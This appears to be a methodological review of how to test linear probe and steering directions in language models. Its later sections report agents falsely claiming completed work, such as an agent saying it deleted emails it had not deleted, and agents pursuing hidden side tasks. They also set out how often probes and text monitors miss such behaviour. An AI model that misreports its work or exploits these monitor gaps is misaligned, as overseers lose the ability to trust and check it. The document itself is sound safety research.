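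Manek's main claim was that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. In Qwen2.5, it was about 97% of the way through the 3B model and 2% of the way through the 14B model. Noël found that AUROC is nearly flat across many layers, so small changes in the sample can move the peak far. Resampling the items moved the peak by a median of 26% of the layers and by as much as 83%. Noël concluded that the peak's position cannot establish that the best layer shifts with model size. But the median movement is much smaller than the jump Manek reported, so judging how much of the shift is noise requires the spread for each model.

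The early peak fits a difference in vocabulary better than early recognition of a test. The 14B model has 48 layers, so a depth of 2% is the first layer, and Manek recorded activations as they entered each layer. At that point, an activation is only its own token's embedding. A direction built there from answer tokens such as "A" and "B" can reflect only the difference between those tokens, and a prompt's score is the average of its tokens' separate scores. This direction still achieved an AUROC of 0.754, the model's best.

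Noël also attributes the disagreement between the two studies to their prompts. The experiment shows that prompts can produce either sign, but not that they caused this disagreement. Both studies appear to have built their directions from the same 203 questions, but they used different models. Formatting may have contributed, since Chaudhary and colleagues found that the standard chat template gave GPT-OSS-20B a much higher score than two alternatives.

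### Choices made after seeing the plot

Noël varied the prompts deliberately and published all 36 results. A researcher who tries several versions and reports only the best will overstate the separation, even if each choice seems reasonable. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping, in which the researcher uses the same data to decide what to test and then to test it. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how this can happen gradually, as researchers alternate between preliminary plots and statistics for months until they no longer know which came first.

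The sign is the simplest example. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) scores probes by the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC on about 124 cases of one kind and 76 of the other. If the groups did not differ, this rule would raise the average score from 0.50 to 0.53, or to 0.58 if applied separately to each of the study's five subsets. That inflation is modest, but the rule also counts some evidence against the hypothesis as a success, such as a deception direction that gives honest texts higher scores. The previous section's deception probe, with an AUROC of 0.196, would pass with a score of 0.804.

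Choosing the layer, token position or pooling rule from the test results has a larger effect, because there are more options. Four token positions, three pooling rules and eight layers make 96 combinations. If the attempts are independent and each group has 20 cases, the best combination would score about 0.75 on pure noise. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only the training texts for this choice, taking the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC.

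Removing examples can matter even more. In the first section's invented test of eight statements, the AUROC was 0.875. Someone might see the low score for "Whales are mammals" on the plot and drop the statement because children often think whales are fish. The AUROC would then be a perfect 1. They would probably have kept the statement if it had scored well.

Knowing about this problem does not prevent it. Noël originally planned to conclude that the framing determines the sign of the trend only if at least 75% of the signs agreed between halves of the data, but only 70% did. After seeing that steeper slopes agreed more often, Noël changed the rule to require 90% agreement among the quarter of framing pairs with the steepest slopes, and this test passed. The final paper discloses the change and relies on the correlation of 0.874, whose threshold was set at the start. Noël also withdrew advice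 to ignore the first and last layers. A new test, with the expected direction fixed in advance, could not determine whether ignoring them helped or harmed reliability.

### Reading only the top-scoring examples

Researchers often interpret a direction by reading the texts with the highest projections. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can mislead. The paper examined single coordinates of BERT's final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, those with the highest scores on coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events with dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects. Each set suggested a clear meaning for the coordinate, but the three meanings were incompatible.

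The researchers then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen each set. Two annotators judged whether each set had a common pattern:

| How the sentences were chosen | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions seemed as meaningful as the model's own coordinates. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction are likely to resemble each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the original paper gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the rates for random directions and for coordinates are each uncertain by about 15 percentage points, so they could still differ moderately. The much lower rate for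 random sets shows that the annotators were not imagining all the patterns, although at least one annotator found a pattern in about half of those sets.

Language models now do much of this reading, with similar problems. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied a common procedure in which one model describes a feature from its top examples and another scores the description. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many candidate directions. In one version of the scoring, the ten features whose descriptions scored best overlapped between random draws of examples no more than chance would predict.

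A better sample includes texts from the whole range of projections. A 2026 puzzle shows why the middle of the range matters, using a small text classifier trained to recognise eight properties, including whether a text mentions food and whether it mentions a country. In a hidden layer with 64 numbers, linear probes detected seven of the properties with AUROCs of at least 0.995. For mentions of a country, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.487, while a nonlinear probe's was 0.987.

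The model had stored both food and countries on one axis. The sign of the projection showed whether the text mentioned food, and its size showed whether the text mentioned a country:

| Projection on the axis | Food | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Far above zero | yes | no |
| Slightly above zero | yes | yes |
| Slightly below zero | no | yes |
| Far below zero | no | no |

The top examples are texts about food, so reading only those would give no reason to suspect that the axis also carried information about countries. An AUROC for countries computed on the raw projection would not show this either, because texts that mention no country lie on both sides of those that do. Squaring the projection raised the AUROC to 0.976. The sign was reversed for this calculation because small squared values indicate a country.

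Plotting the full distribution for each group shows such differences in spread. But a researcher who decides to square the projections after seeing the plot has made another analysis choice and should therefore confirm the result on new texts.

### A test plan to write before scoring

The researcher should date and store the one-page plan below before calculating any test score. The right-hand column gives example entries for an invented study of whether a direction in one open model indicates that the model is being tested.

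| Part of the plan | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Which group will score higher, and by how much | Tasks framed as tests will score higher than the same tasks framed as ordinary use, with a mean AUROC of at least 0.75 |
| Rival explanation | A correlate that could give the same result, and a test that tells them apart | The direction tracks mentions of being watched. A separate set has 50 prompts for each combination of tested or not and watched or not |
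| Building set | How to construct the direction | Ten test framings and ten use framings, in ten pairs with none repeated, around the same 40 tasks. The direction is the average of the ten differences of means |
| Sign | Which end is positive | Test framings are positive. An AUROC below 0.5 counts against the prediction |
| Layer rule | How to choose the layer without test data | The earliest layer with the highest AUROC in the building set, leaving out each framing pair in turn |
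| Token | Position and pooling | The last token of the prompt, with no pooling |
| Test set | Size, source and permitted exclusions | Ten new framing pairs around 50 new tasks, with no exclusions |
| Statistic | The main number and its uncertainty | The mean of ten AUROCs, one per framing pair, with a 95% interval based on how much they vary |
| Controls | What the direction has to beat | Directions built from differences between use framings or between test framings, and a word-count classifier trained on the building set |
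| Failure | Results that would contradict the claim | The mean is below 0.75, or below the best 5% of control directions, or no better than the word counter. For the rival explanation, the effect of being tested is not clearly above zero |

If the direction fails only the last test, the researcher can still claim that it separates the new framings, but not that it tracks being tested.

The interval treats each framing pair as one observation, because 50 tasks with the same introduction provide little information about other introductions. Treating all the prompts as independent would make the interval too narrow. If the ten AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the interval extends about 0.07 on either side of the mean.

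In this example, control directions can come from contrasting five of the use framings with the other five, which removes the difference between tests and ordinary use but keeps the variation in wording. There are 252 ways to do this, counting both signs, and another 252 with the test framings. Each control direction should go through the same layer rule. The usual control, swapping labels within pairs, would not work here. With identical task texts, every task gives almost the same difference between framings, so random swaps mostly produce the original direction with a random sign.

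The passing score also needs checking in advance. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) planned to use pairs of matched cases to test whether a probe could identify an option that a model had not chosen. A probe that was only guessing seemed to have a 0.25 probability of getting both cases right. In simulations, however, a probe with no information could reach 0.50 if its two guesses were always opposite, because it would then get both cases right or both wrong. Sion changed the measure before collecting the data.

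*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence from research on people that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, though part of that difference may come from which researchers choose to register. Registering a plan prevents later choices from affecting the result, but it cannot correct a poor design. If Noël had registered only the private-chat framing, the result would still have depended on that framing.

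### Blind labels and a record of every run

In the example, the labels follow from how the researcher wrote the prompts. When people label natural conversations, they may resolve doubtful cases in favour of the hypothesis if they can see the projections. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend hiding the automated scores and the expected results from raters and showing them the cases in random order. At least two people should label each case independently, because individuals differ. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, one annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per set of sentences and another recorded 1.6.

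The same approach works for interpreting a direction. A colleague can take texts with high, middle and low projections onto the direction, mix them with sets of texts from random directions, and hide which direction each set came from. The reader writes down any pattern before learning the source, then uses it to predict the projections of new texts.

The final report should list every direction, layer, prompt set and scoring rule that the researcher tried, including pilots and failures. Readers need the number of attempts to work out how high the best score would be by chance. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) is a useful model because its table labels each analysis as registered in advance, added later with a rule written before the result, exploratory, or a pilot. In one registered test, accuracy improved by 6.4 percentage points, short of the required 8.25, and the table lists the outcome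 as unclear.

Researchers who study several models can write a separate plan for each. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), the researchers fixed the layers, sign rule, predictions and passing scores for each model before seeing its held-out results. They set the passing scores for later models based on what they learned from earlier ones.

Such plans can produce unwelcome results, as two published failures show. Sion scored an earlier registered probe only once on a sealed test set of 293 pairs. The probe got both cases right in 2.0% of the pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice, and Sion reported that the probe did not meet the criterion. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied directions that make a model perform a task. The researchers had chosen capitalising a word as a negative control and predicted a score of at most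 0.05. The average was 0.473, and they published the wrong prediction alongside the result.

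## What happens when activations are moved along the direction

Even a well-planned test on new prompts shows only that activations differ along a direction. To find out how the difference affects the rest of the network, researchers edit the activations and let the model continue from the edited values. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) sets the demanding standard that moving the activation should change the output as changing the input would.

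### Three edits and their controls

Adding a direction to the activations, often called steering, tests whether increasing the component along that direction is enough to produce a behaviour. Removing the component tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Swapping in the component from another input tests a more specific prediction, such as that the model will write "are" instead of "is" when the component comes from an input with a plural subject.

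| Edit | New activation | Random control of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | a + αd | a + αu |
| Removing | a − (a · d)d | a − (a · d)u |
| Swapping | a + ((s − a) · d)d | a + ((s − a) · d)u |

In the table, u is a random unit vector and s is the other input's activation. Each control moves the activation as far as the real edit does. For the last two edits, many studies use a weaker control that removes or swaps the activation's own component along u. In D dimensions, that component's length is typically only ‖a‖/√D, or about 2% of the activation's length when D is 2,304. This weaker control barely changes the activation, so if the real edit has a larger effect, that may show only that larger edits have larger effects.

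### Perfect detection with little control

Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B-it about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000. They compared two detection directions with the vocabulary-based refusal direction described earlier. The first, the difference of means, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. The second contrasted cautious openers in the vocabulary, such as "Unfortunately", with confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris", and had a cosine of 0.12, an angle of about 83°.

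Adding the vocabulary-based detection direction at layers 20 to 25 reduced fabricated answers about 100 invented entities from about 70% to 40%, whereas adding the difference of means backfired, as described earlier. In a separate check, removing the detection component barely changed the next-token prediction. For the Norlandia question, the model still gave "Nor" about 99% of the probability.

For comparison, they studied whether the model puts code fences around data in JSON, a common text format. Their direction was the vocabulary row for an opening brace minus the row for the fence. It separated the two formats, and adding it removed the fences from every reply, while none of 100 random directions did. This success is less surprising because adding the direction raises the brace's score by construction, and the edit comes in the last few layers. A direction built from activations for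 the same behaviour was nearly perpendicular to this one.

The cosine between the vocabulary-based detection and refusal directions was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. Galeone and colleagues treat this as a consistent signature of the gap between detection and control, though they found that it does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. The value may come partly from their word lists. Both directions promote "I" and demote "The", while one promotes "It" and the other demotes it. If the rows for different tokens were perpendicular and equally long, apart from a component that all tokens share, these overlaps alone would give a cosine of

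(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.11

They also rotated the detection direction by 15° towards the refusal direction. On new questions, adding the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented entities and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one false refusal among 55 real entities. It is unclear how much the rotation helps, because this test compared the rotated direction with no edit rather than with the unrotated direction. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question.

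### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Pushing activations far enough along almost any direction changes a model's output, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. They tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten layers in each of three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probing directions.

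A simple calculation explains much of this. Suppose that a push affects the behaviour only through its component along the difference of means. The effect of pushing along a probe direction, as a fraction of the effect of pushing along the difference of means, is then the cosine between the two directions times the ratio of the push strengths. Near the best probe, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on disruption allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as those along the difference of means. For truthfulness in the Llama model, the calculation predicts 38% of the effect of the difference of means, and the measured effect was 21%.

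The ranking also depends on the prompt. When Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the truthfulness prompts, the effect of steering Gemma along the difference of means fell from 0.56 to 0.19. Without the instruction, a direction near the best probe steered 1.3 times as strongly as the difference of means, but directions somewhat closer to the difference of means still steered best.

They steered three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions. Among wrong answers that the models rarely repeated when asked again, this raised the share that became "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. As a control, random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. The direction did more than random directions, but part of its effect came from answers that almost any disturbance would have changed.

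### What removal does to a separation

The largest removal experiment, in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), measured the separation between groups of activations rather than the models' behaviour. It covered 17 concepts, including deception, urgency and negation, in 29 base models. Henry computed each concept's direction as a difference of means from about 250 contrast pairs, removed it partway through or near the end of the network, and measured how far apart the two groups still were at the final layer. Across 472 combinations of concept and model, removing the concept direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. In every combination, it reduced the separation more than removing any of the ten random directions did.

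Random directions should give roughly this result, because the squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed one averages 1/D, where D is the model's width. For these models, 1/D is between 0.02% and 0.20%. Henry warns against using the ratio of the two reductions (median about 2,550) as an effect size, because doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio, whatever the concept.

The 66.3% average is somewhat too high for the whole study because Henry left out 21 combinations in which removal did not reduce the separation. Counting those as zero would lower the average to 63.5%. Most of the 21 came from two GPT-2 models, in which removal often increased the separation.

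The result shows that much of the separation lies along the direction, but not that the model uses the direction. Henry's score divides the distance between the group means by the spread within the groups. Removing a difference of means at the layer where it was computed reduces that distance to zero, whatever later layers do. Where Henry could measure it, the cosine between the removed direction and the difference of means at the next layer averaged 0.83. At that cosine, removing the direction at the next layer leaves √(1 − 0.83²) = 0.56 of the distance. This calculation doesn't involve the model's answers, so a difference in topic that the model carries through the residual stream but never uses would produce a similar reduction.

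Henry likewise describes the finding as a claim about reading the concept, and did not run the planned behavioural version. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot-control models, makes the same point about probes for movement. The probes explained 97% to 98% of the variance, and removing their directions reduced this to about zero by construction, so only a change in behaviour can show that a model needs the removed component.

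### The case for a necessity check

Researchers often accept a direction once it detects a behaviour and changes that behaviour when added to the activations. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes this combination as a stronger test than either part alone. It still tests only sufficiency, because a direction that mostly represents a correlate can change the behaviour if enough of it is added. A safety monitor that reads such a direction could keep a high AUROC while the behaviour depends on something else, so validation should also test the effect of removing the direction.

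Removing a direction can also mislead. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's harm coordinate exceeds 0.5, and a second coordinate, for alarming phrasing, has no effect on refusal. Measured from the average harmless request, typical harmful requests are at (1, 3). The normalized difference of means is d = (1, 3)/√10, and the phrasing coordinate accounts for 90% of its squared length.

Adding 3.16d raises the harm coordinate by 1, so the model refuses harmless requests. Removing d moves a typical harmful request from (1, 3) to (0, 0), so the model complies. But removing d moves a harmful request in plain language only from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.3), and the model still refuses it. A removal test therefore needs the same opposed cases as a detection test, because without them the direction would seem both sufficient and necessary for refusal.

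In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a truth probe matter to behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common.

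Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for alignment changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not simply broken it.

The controls matched the number of features but not the size of the edit. The general shift in next-token probabilities was 0.11 for the shared features, 0.05 for the 16 most aligned with the probe and almost zero for random ones. The rates of changed answers followed the same order, so part of the difference may come from the size of the edit. The direction of the changes is better evidence. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy did not improve, so the features affected which word the model chose without making it honest.

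### A label that describes the context

Researchers who name a feature after its top-scoring texts usually check the name by adding the feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tried a range of strengths in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They added one feature in Qwen3-1.7B while the model answered questions about its identity, with 96 replies at each strength. The feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because its top texts contained phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The model's activations had an average length of about 1,577.

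| Amount added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the model wrote about being deep in contemplation. If the direction simply caused disclaimers, adding it should have kept their rate high instead. The label described the context where the feature is active, which was a poor guide to the feature's effect.

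Many of the contemplative replies were repetitive, and only 12 of the 96 passed a stricter test for repeated phrases. The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B-it, where subtracting 200 units of a similar feature lowered the disclaimer rate from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share of replies in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. These replies were about as varied as normal text. The label predicts fewer disclaimers after subtraction, so only the new voice contradicts it. A search of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch of this kind.

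Large edits also push activations outside their normal range. Galeone and colleagues' models repeated "Paris" or "Tok" when the edits were too large. In Qwen, a standard check for loops and very short replies missed subtler damage at +500, where the vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal. Random directions also reduced the variety, to 65% of normal, at a strength that distorted the activations about as much as the largest feature edits. The control therefore has to show that the direction's effect differs in kind from general damage.

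Moving activations outside their normal range does not always matter. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguishes harmless departures, which do not affect the later computation, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways (as explained in Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026, *Whose Effect Is It?*).

### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that even a modest swap can activate a dormant pathway. Its smallest example is a network that copies its input x. The network stores three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number doesn't affect the output, and the second is dormant because it is always zero.

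Suppose the input is 1. Replacing the activation's component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the component from input 5 changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This appears to show that v carries the input, but the network normally passes the input to the output only through the third number, which v excludes. The two inputs also differ in the first number, which the output ignores. Moving along v converts that difference into a change in the second number, which is normally 0 but affects the output.

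They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The correct answer is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by the effect of swaps, to look for a direction that carried the order of the names. They applied DAS in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant, and in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that certain later weights map to zero. For the feed-forward layer, these are the weights of its output matrix. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

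| Swapped component | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Changing activations along the direction in the feed-forward layer had a large effect, even though swapping the whole layer's activations slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. They considered the residual stream less prone to it and validated the direction there with further experiments.

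In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the term "illusion". The feed-forward direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpreted as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also argued that the test would reject good directions. In the small network, the direction (0, 0, 1) picks out the number that carries the input. Removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this shorter vector keeps only 20% of the effect.

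That objection applies only if the vector is left shorter than length one. If it is rescaled to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' swap formula requires, it keeps 100% of the effect, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues expected from rescaling. But the misleading direction v also keeps 100%, because removing its ignored part leaves the same direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5. Without rescaling, v keeps 40%. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in the small network, with or without rescaling. It can be more informative in GPT-2's feed-forward layer, which has many outputs.

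### Comparing a swap with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz instead use the effect of swapping the whole activation as their reference. This swap involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself produces at that location. Let w be the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation, and let Δ = s − a be the change when s replaces a. For small changes, swapping the whole activation changes the score by w · Δ, while swapping only the component along d changes it by (w · d)(d · Δ). The individual effects over a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to w · Δ, so one direction can have more effect than the whole activation only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

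If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the best single direction has an effect of

(1 + cos θ) / (2 cos θ)

times the effect of the whole activation. At 79.7°, the median angle in Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks with two possible answers, this is 3.3. In one film-review task, DAS reached 2.98 times the whole effect at the last layer. When they trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input instead of rewarding ever larger effects, most of the excess disappeared.

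The excess can be larger inside the network. Editing along the DAS direction at the word "cherished" in layer 10 of the model for that task had 8.5 times the effect of swapping the whole activation. Preventing the edit from changing later attention patterns removed 89% of its effect. DAS's lead in *CausalGym* also came partly from such excess, so a larger effect alone is not evidence of a better explanation.

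Swapping the whole activation does not settle whether the extra effect should be called an illusion. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure, and an edit can reveal what a network is capable of. But an effect that swapping the whole activation does not produce is weak evidence about what the model normally does.

### When an intervention finds no effect

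A negative result can also be wrong, because another pathway may take over. Suppose a model refuses if either of two signals is present. When both are present, an edit stops the refusal only if it removes both. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that backup components in language models become active when an edit disables another component.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a possible case of redundancy in Qwen. Subtracting any one of three features at moderate strength left ordinary tasks such as writing a recipe intact, but subtracting all three together produced templates filled with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 replies. The combined edit was nearly twice as large as a single one, but subtracting one feature at double strength produced such codes in only 1 of 90 replies, and subtracting random directions of similar size did so in 6 of 2,400. Five other sets of three features produced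 none in 360 replies, though they damaged the text in other ways. The contrast with random directions is clear, but the comparison with a single feature rests on few cases.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much researchers can miss when they edit one location at a time. In one family of cubic models with simple connections between locations, they cannot detect 30% of the possible dimensions of behaviour this way when there are two locations, and 71.4% when there are five.

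The outcome measure can also hide an effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear direction identified the truth perfectly, but one trained model never answered truthfully in 1,000 trials per condition, with or without the direction added. The largest edit was only 8.6% of the typical activation length, so it may have moved the model towards a truthful answer without changing its choice. Measuring the log odds of the two answers would show a partial change like this.

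### Detectors that are useful without being causal

A direction can detect a behaviour without causing it. Sadeghi and Becker used a probe to choose which trivia questions to steer towards "unknown". For the same loss of correct answers, this turned more of the uncertain errors into abstentions than steering every question did. The gains were 29 against 25 percentage points in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma. However, the method passed their preset test only in Qwen. A simpler rule based on the uncertainty of the first answer token passed in Llama instead, so the probe was not clearly the better detector.

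A detector that flags likely errors only needs to score new cases accurately, so requiring every detector to pass a removal test would discard useful ones. The test is still informative for a detector that will be used for a long time. If removing the direction leaves the behaviour unchanged, later training could erase the signal while the behaviour continues, so the detector needs to be retested on newly labelled cases whenever the model changes.

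## Separation in working agents and when positives are rare

Most of the test sets described so far were about half positive, but when a detector is used on working agents, a deceptive report or a dangerous request might turn up once in a thousand cases or less. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the proportion of positives, but AUROC does not, because it compares one positive case with one negative case at a time.

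### How a high AUROC can hide false alarms

AUROC is also the average true-positive rate (TPR) over all false-positive rates (FPR) from 0 to 100%, so false-positive rates below 1% get only a hundredth of the weight. A detector that caught no positives until its FPR reached 1%, and all of them from there on, would have an AUROC of 0.99. It would be useless to anyone who could tolerate only one false alarm per 1,000 negative cases.

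If π is the share of positive cases, the share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

When one case in 1,000 is positive, half of the alarms are real only if TPR is 999 times FPR. Even a detector that catches every positive then needs an FPR of about 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the FPR is below 0.1%, a researcher would have to score about 3,000 negative cases without a single false alarm.

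### Deceptive reports by agents

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave language-model agents everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping, then put them under pressure, for example by corrupting a file or limiting the number of searches. One agent used up its search quota without deleting any of the emails it was supposed to delete, then reported that it had deleted them all. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each agent's reports with the record of its tools' outputs and labelled a run as falsification if the agent explicitly claimed something that the record contradicted.

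The researchers replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted a logistic probe to its activations at layer 27. They scored each run by the highest score of any token in the agent's text. On 37 runs with falsification and 295 without, the AUROC was 0.979. The table applies the published detection rates to 100,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and treats both rates as per-case.

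| False-positive rate | Positives caught | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

A reviewer would have to read about 36 alarms to find one real case at the 2% threshold, and about 54 at the 1% threshold. The stricter threshold has lower precision because it halves the false alarms but loses two-thirds of the real ones. This may be due to the small sample. The 2% threshold catches 21 of the 37 positive runs and the 1% threshold catches 7, so the 95% intervals for the detection rates are roughly 41% to 71% and 10% to 34%.

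Detection was much worse than one would expect from the AUROC alone. If both groups followed normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would imply a TPR of 71% at the 1% threshold, though precision would still be only 6.6%.

The published rates also use different units. Zhang and colleagues set the false-positive rate per agent turn but counted detections per run, and a run averages 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would flag 28% of honest runs. The true share must be lower if the AUROC compares whole runs. In that case, at most 2.1% of pairs of one honest and one positive run can be in the wrong order. Each flagged honest run outscores the 43.2% of positive runs below the threshold, so at most 0.021/0.432, or 4.9%, of honest runs are flagged. False alarms would then have to cluster in a few runs, but precision per run could still be as low as 1.1%.

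Combining this probe with two others, one for concealing a known problem and one for evasive wording, lowered the AUROC to 0.943. The combined detector caught 35.9% of positives at the 2% threshold. The combined test had only 39 positive runs, so it provides little evidence about the two extra categories.

### Balanced and unbalanced tests of the same detectors

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detectors for 500 concepts in two Gemma models, first with equal numbers of positive and negative passages. They then added 3,600 negatives per concept, which left about 1% of the passages positive. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. The ranking of the methods changed little, but scores fell sharply for two methods that were already weak. One used the main axis of variation among the positive activations. The other, linear artificial tomography (LAT), used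 the main axis of the differences between randomly paired activations.

Some of this fall comes from how F1 is defined. The next table shows the best F1 a detector could reach if its scores followed normal distributions of equal width. The AUROCs in the first two rows are the averages from *AxBench*, and the F1 values are calculated, not measured.

| Detector | AUROC | Best F1, half positive | Best F1, 1% positive |
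|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Flagging everything | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

On balanced data, LAT does barely better than flagging every passage. The difference of means looks excellent on balanced data, but at 1% positive its best threshold would miss most of the positives, and most of the passages it flagged would still be false positives. The real decline was probably smaller for the better methods, because the balanced test included difficult negatives that used a word related to the concept in another sense, and the added negatives were probably easier. On the other hand, the researchers chose each threshold to maximise F1 on the same passages they scored, which inflates every method's score.

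### Probes for knowing falsehoods

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison of probes with text-based monitors. They trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. Most of their 163,016 training transcripts contain the evidence for the label. For example, if a tool returns one result and the assistant reports another, a competent model has reason to know that the report is false.

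The researchers made about three-quarters of the transcripts by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no reply to material from existing datasets. "Yes" is false after a wrong answer and true after a right one, so the label depends on both the first answer and the reply. Other transcripts come from deception games, models under pressure to lie and models playing disreputable characters. The researchers balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages.

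They compared four kinds of probe, each reading six layers. Only the simplest, an average of linear probes, corresponds to a set of directions. Another kind adds a small neural network at each layer, and the two most flexible combine information across layers and tokens.

The test used agents working on long computer tasks. In some runs, the agent was also told to pursue a second task that the user had not requested. After every step, the researchers appended a question about whether the agent had done anything unrequested or worked on a hidden task. They then took the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". Every step from the start of the second task on counted as positive.

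At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the positive steps than Kimi K3, a large open model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Differences like this barely show up in AUROC. On one set of tasks, the probe and another text monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, had AUROCs of 0.980 and 0.976 but caught 73% and 35% of the positive steps. Some of that gap comes from the 0.6% of requests that Haiku refused or its provider blocked. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave each of these the maximum suspicion score, which could use up more than half of the permitted false positives.

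Whether probes or text monitors caught more positive steps also depended on the model and the threshold. For runs by Kimi K3, the text monitor GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of positive steps at the 1% threshold, and the best probe caught 64.5%. For runs by Nemotron-3 Ultra, the best probe led at 1%, but at 5% it caught 79% and Haiku caught 89%. The probes cost far less to run, which may matter more than a difference of a few percentage points.

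Small models gave much weaker results. The best probe caught 14% of positive steps at the 1% threshold in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, 46% at 9 billion and 73% to 75% from 27 billion upwards. In the Nemotron family, the figure rose from 23% in the smallest model to 46% in the largest. Small models may track their own departures from the task less well, but the wording of the appended question also mattered more for them. It changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 in the smallest Qwen model and by at most 0.06 from 9 billion parameters up. The test also used each model's own runs, so its difficulty varied between models.

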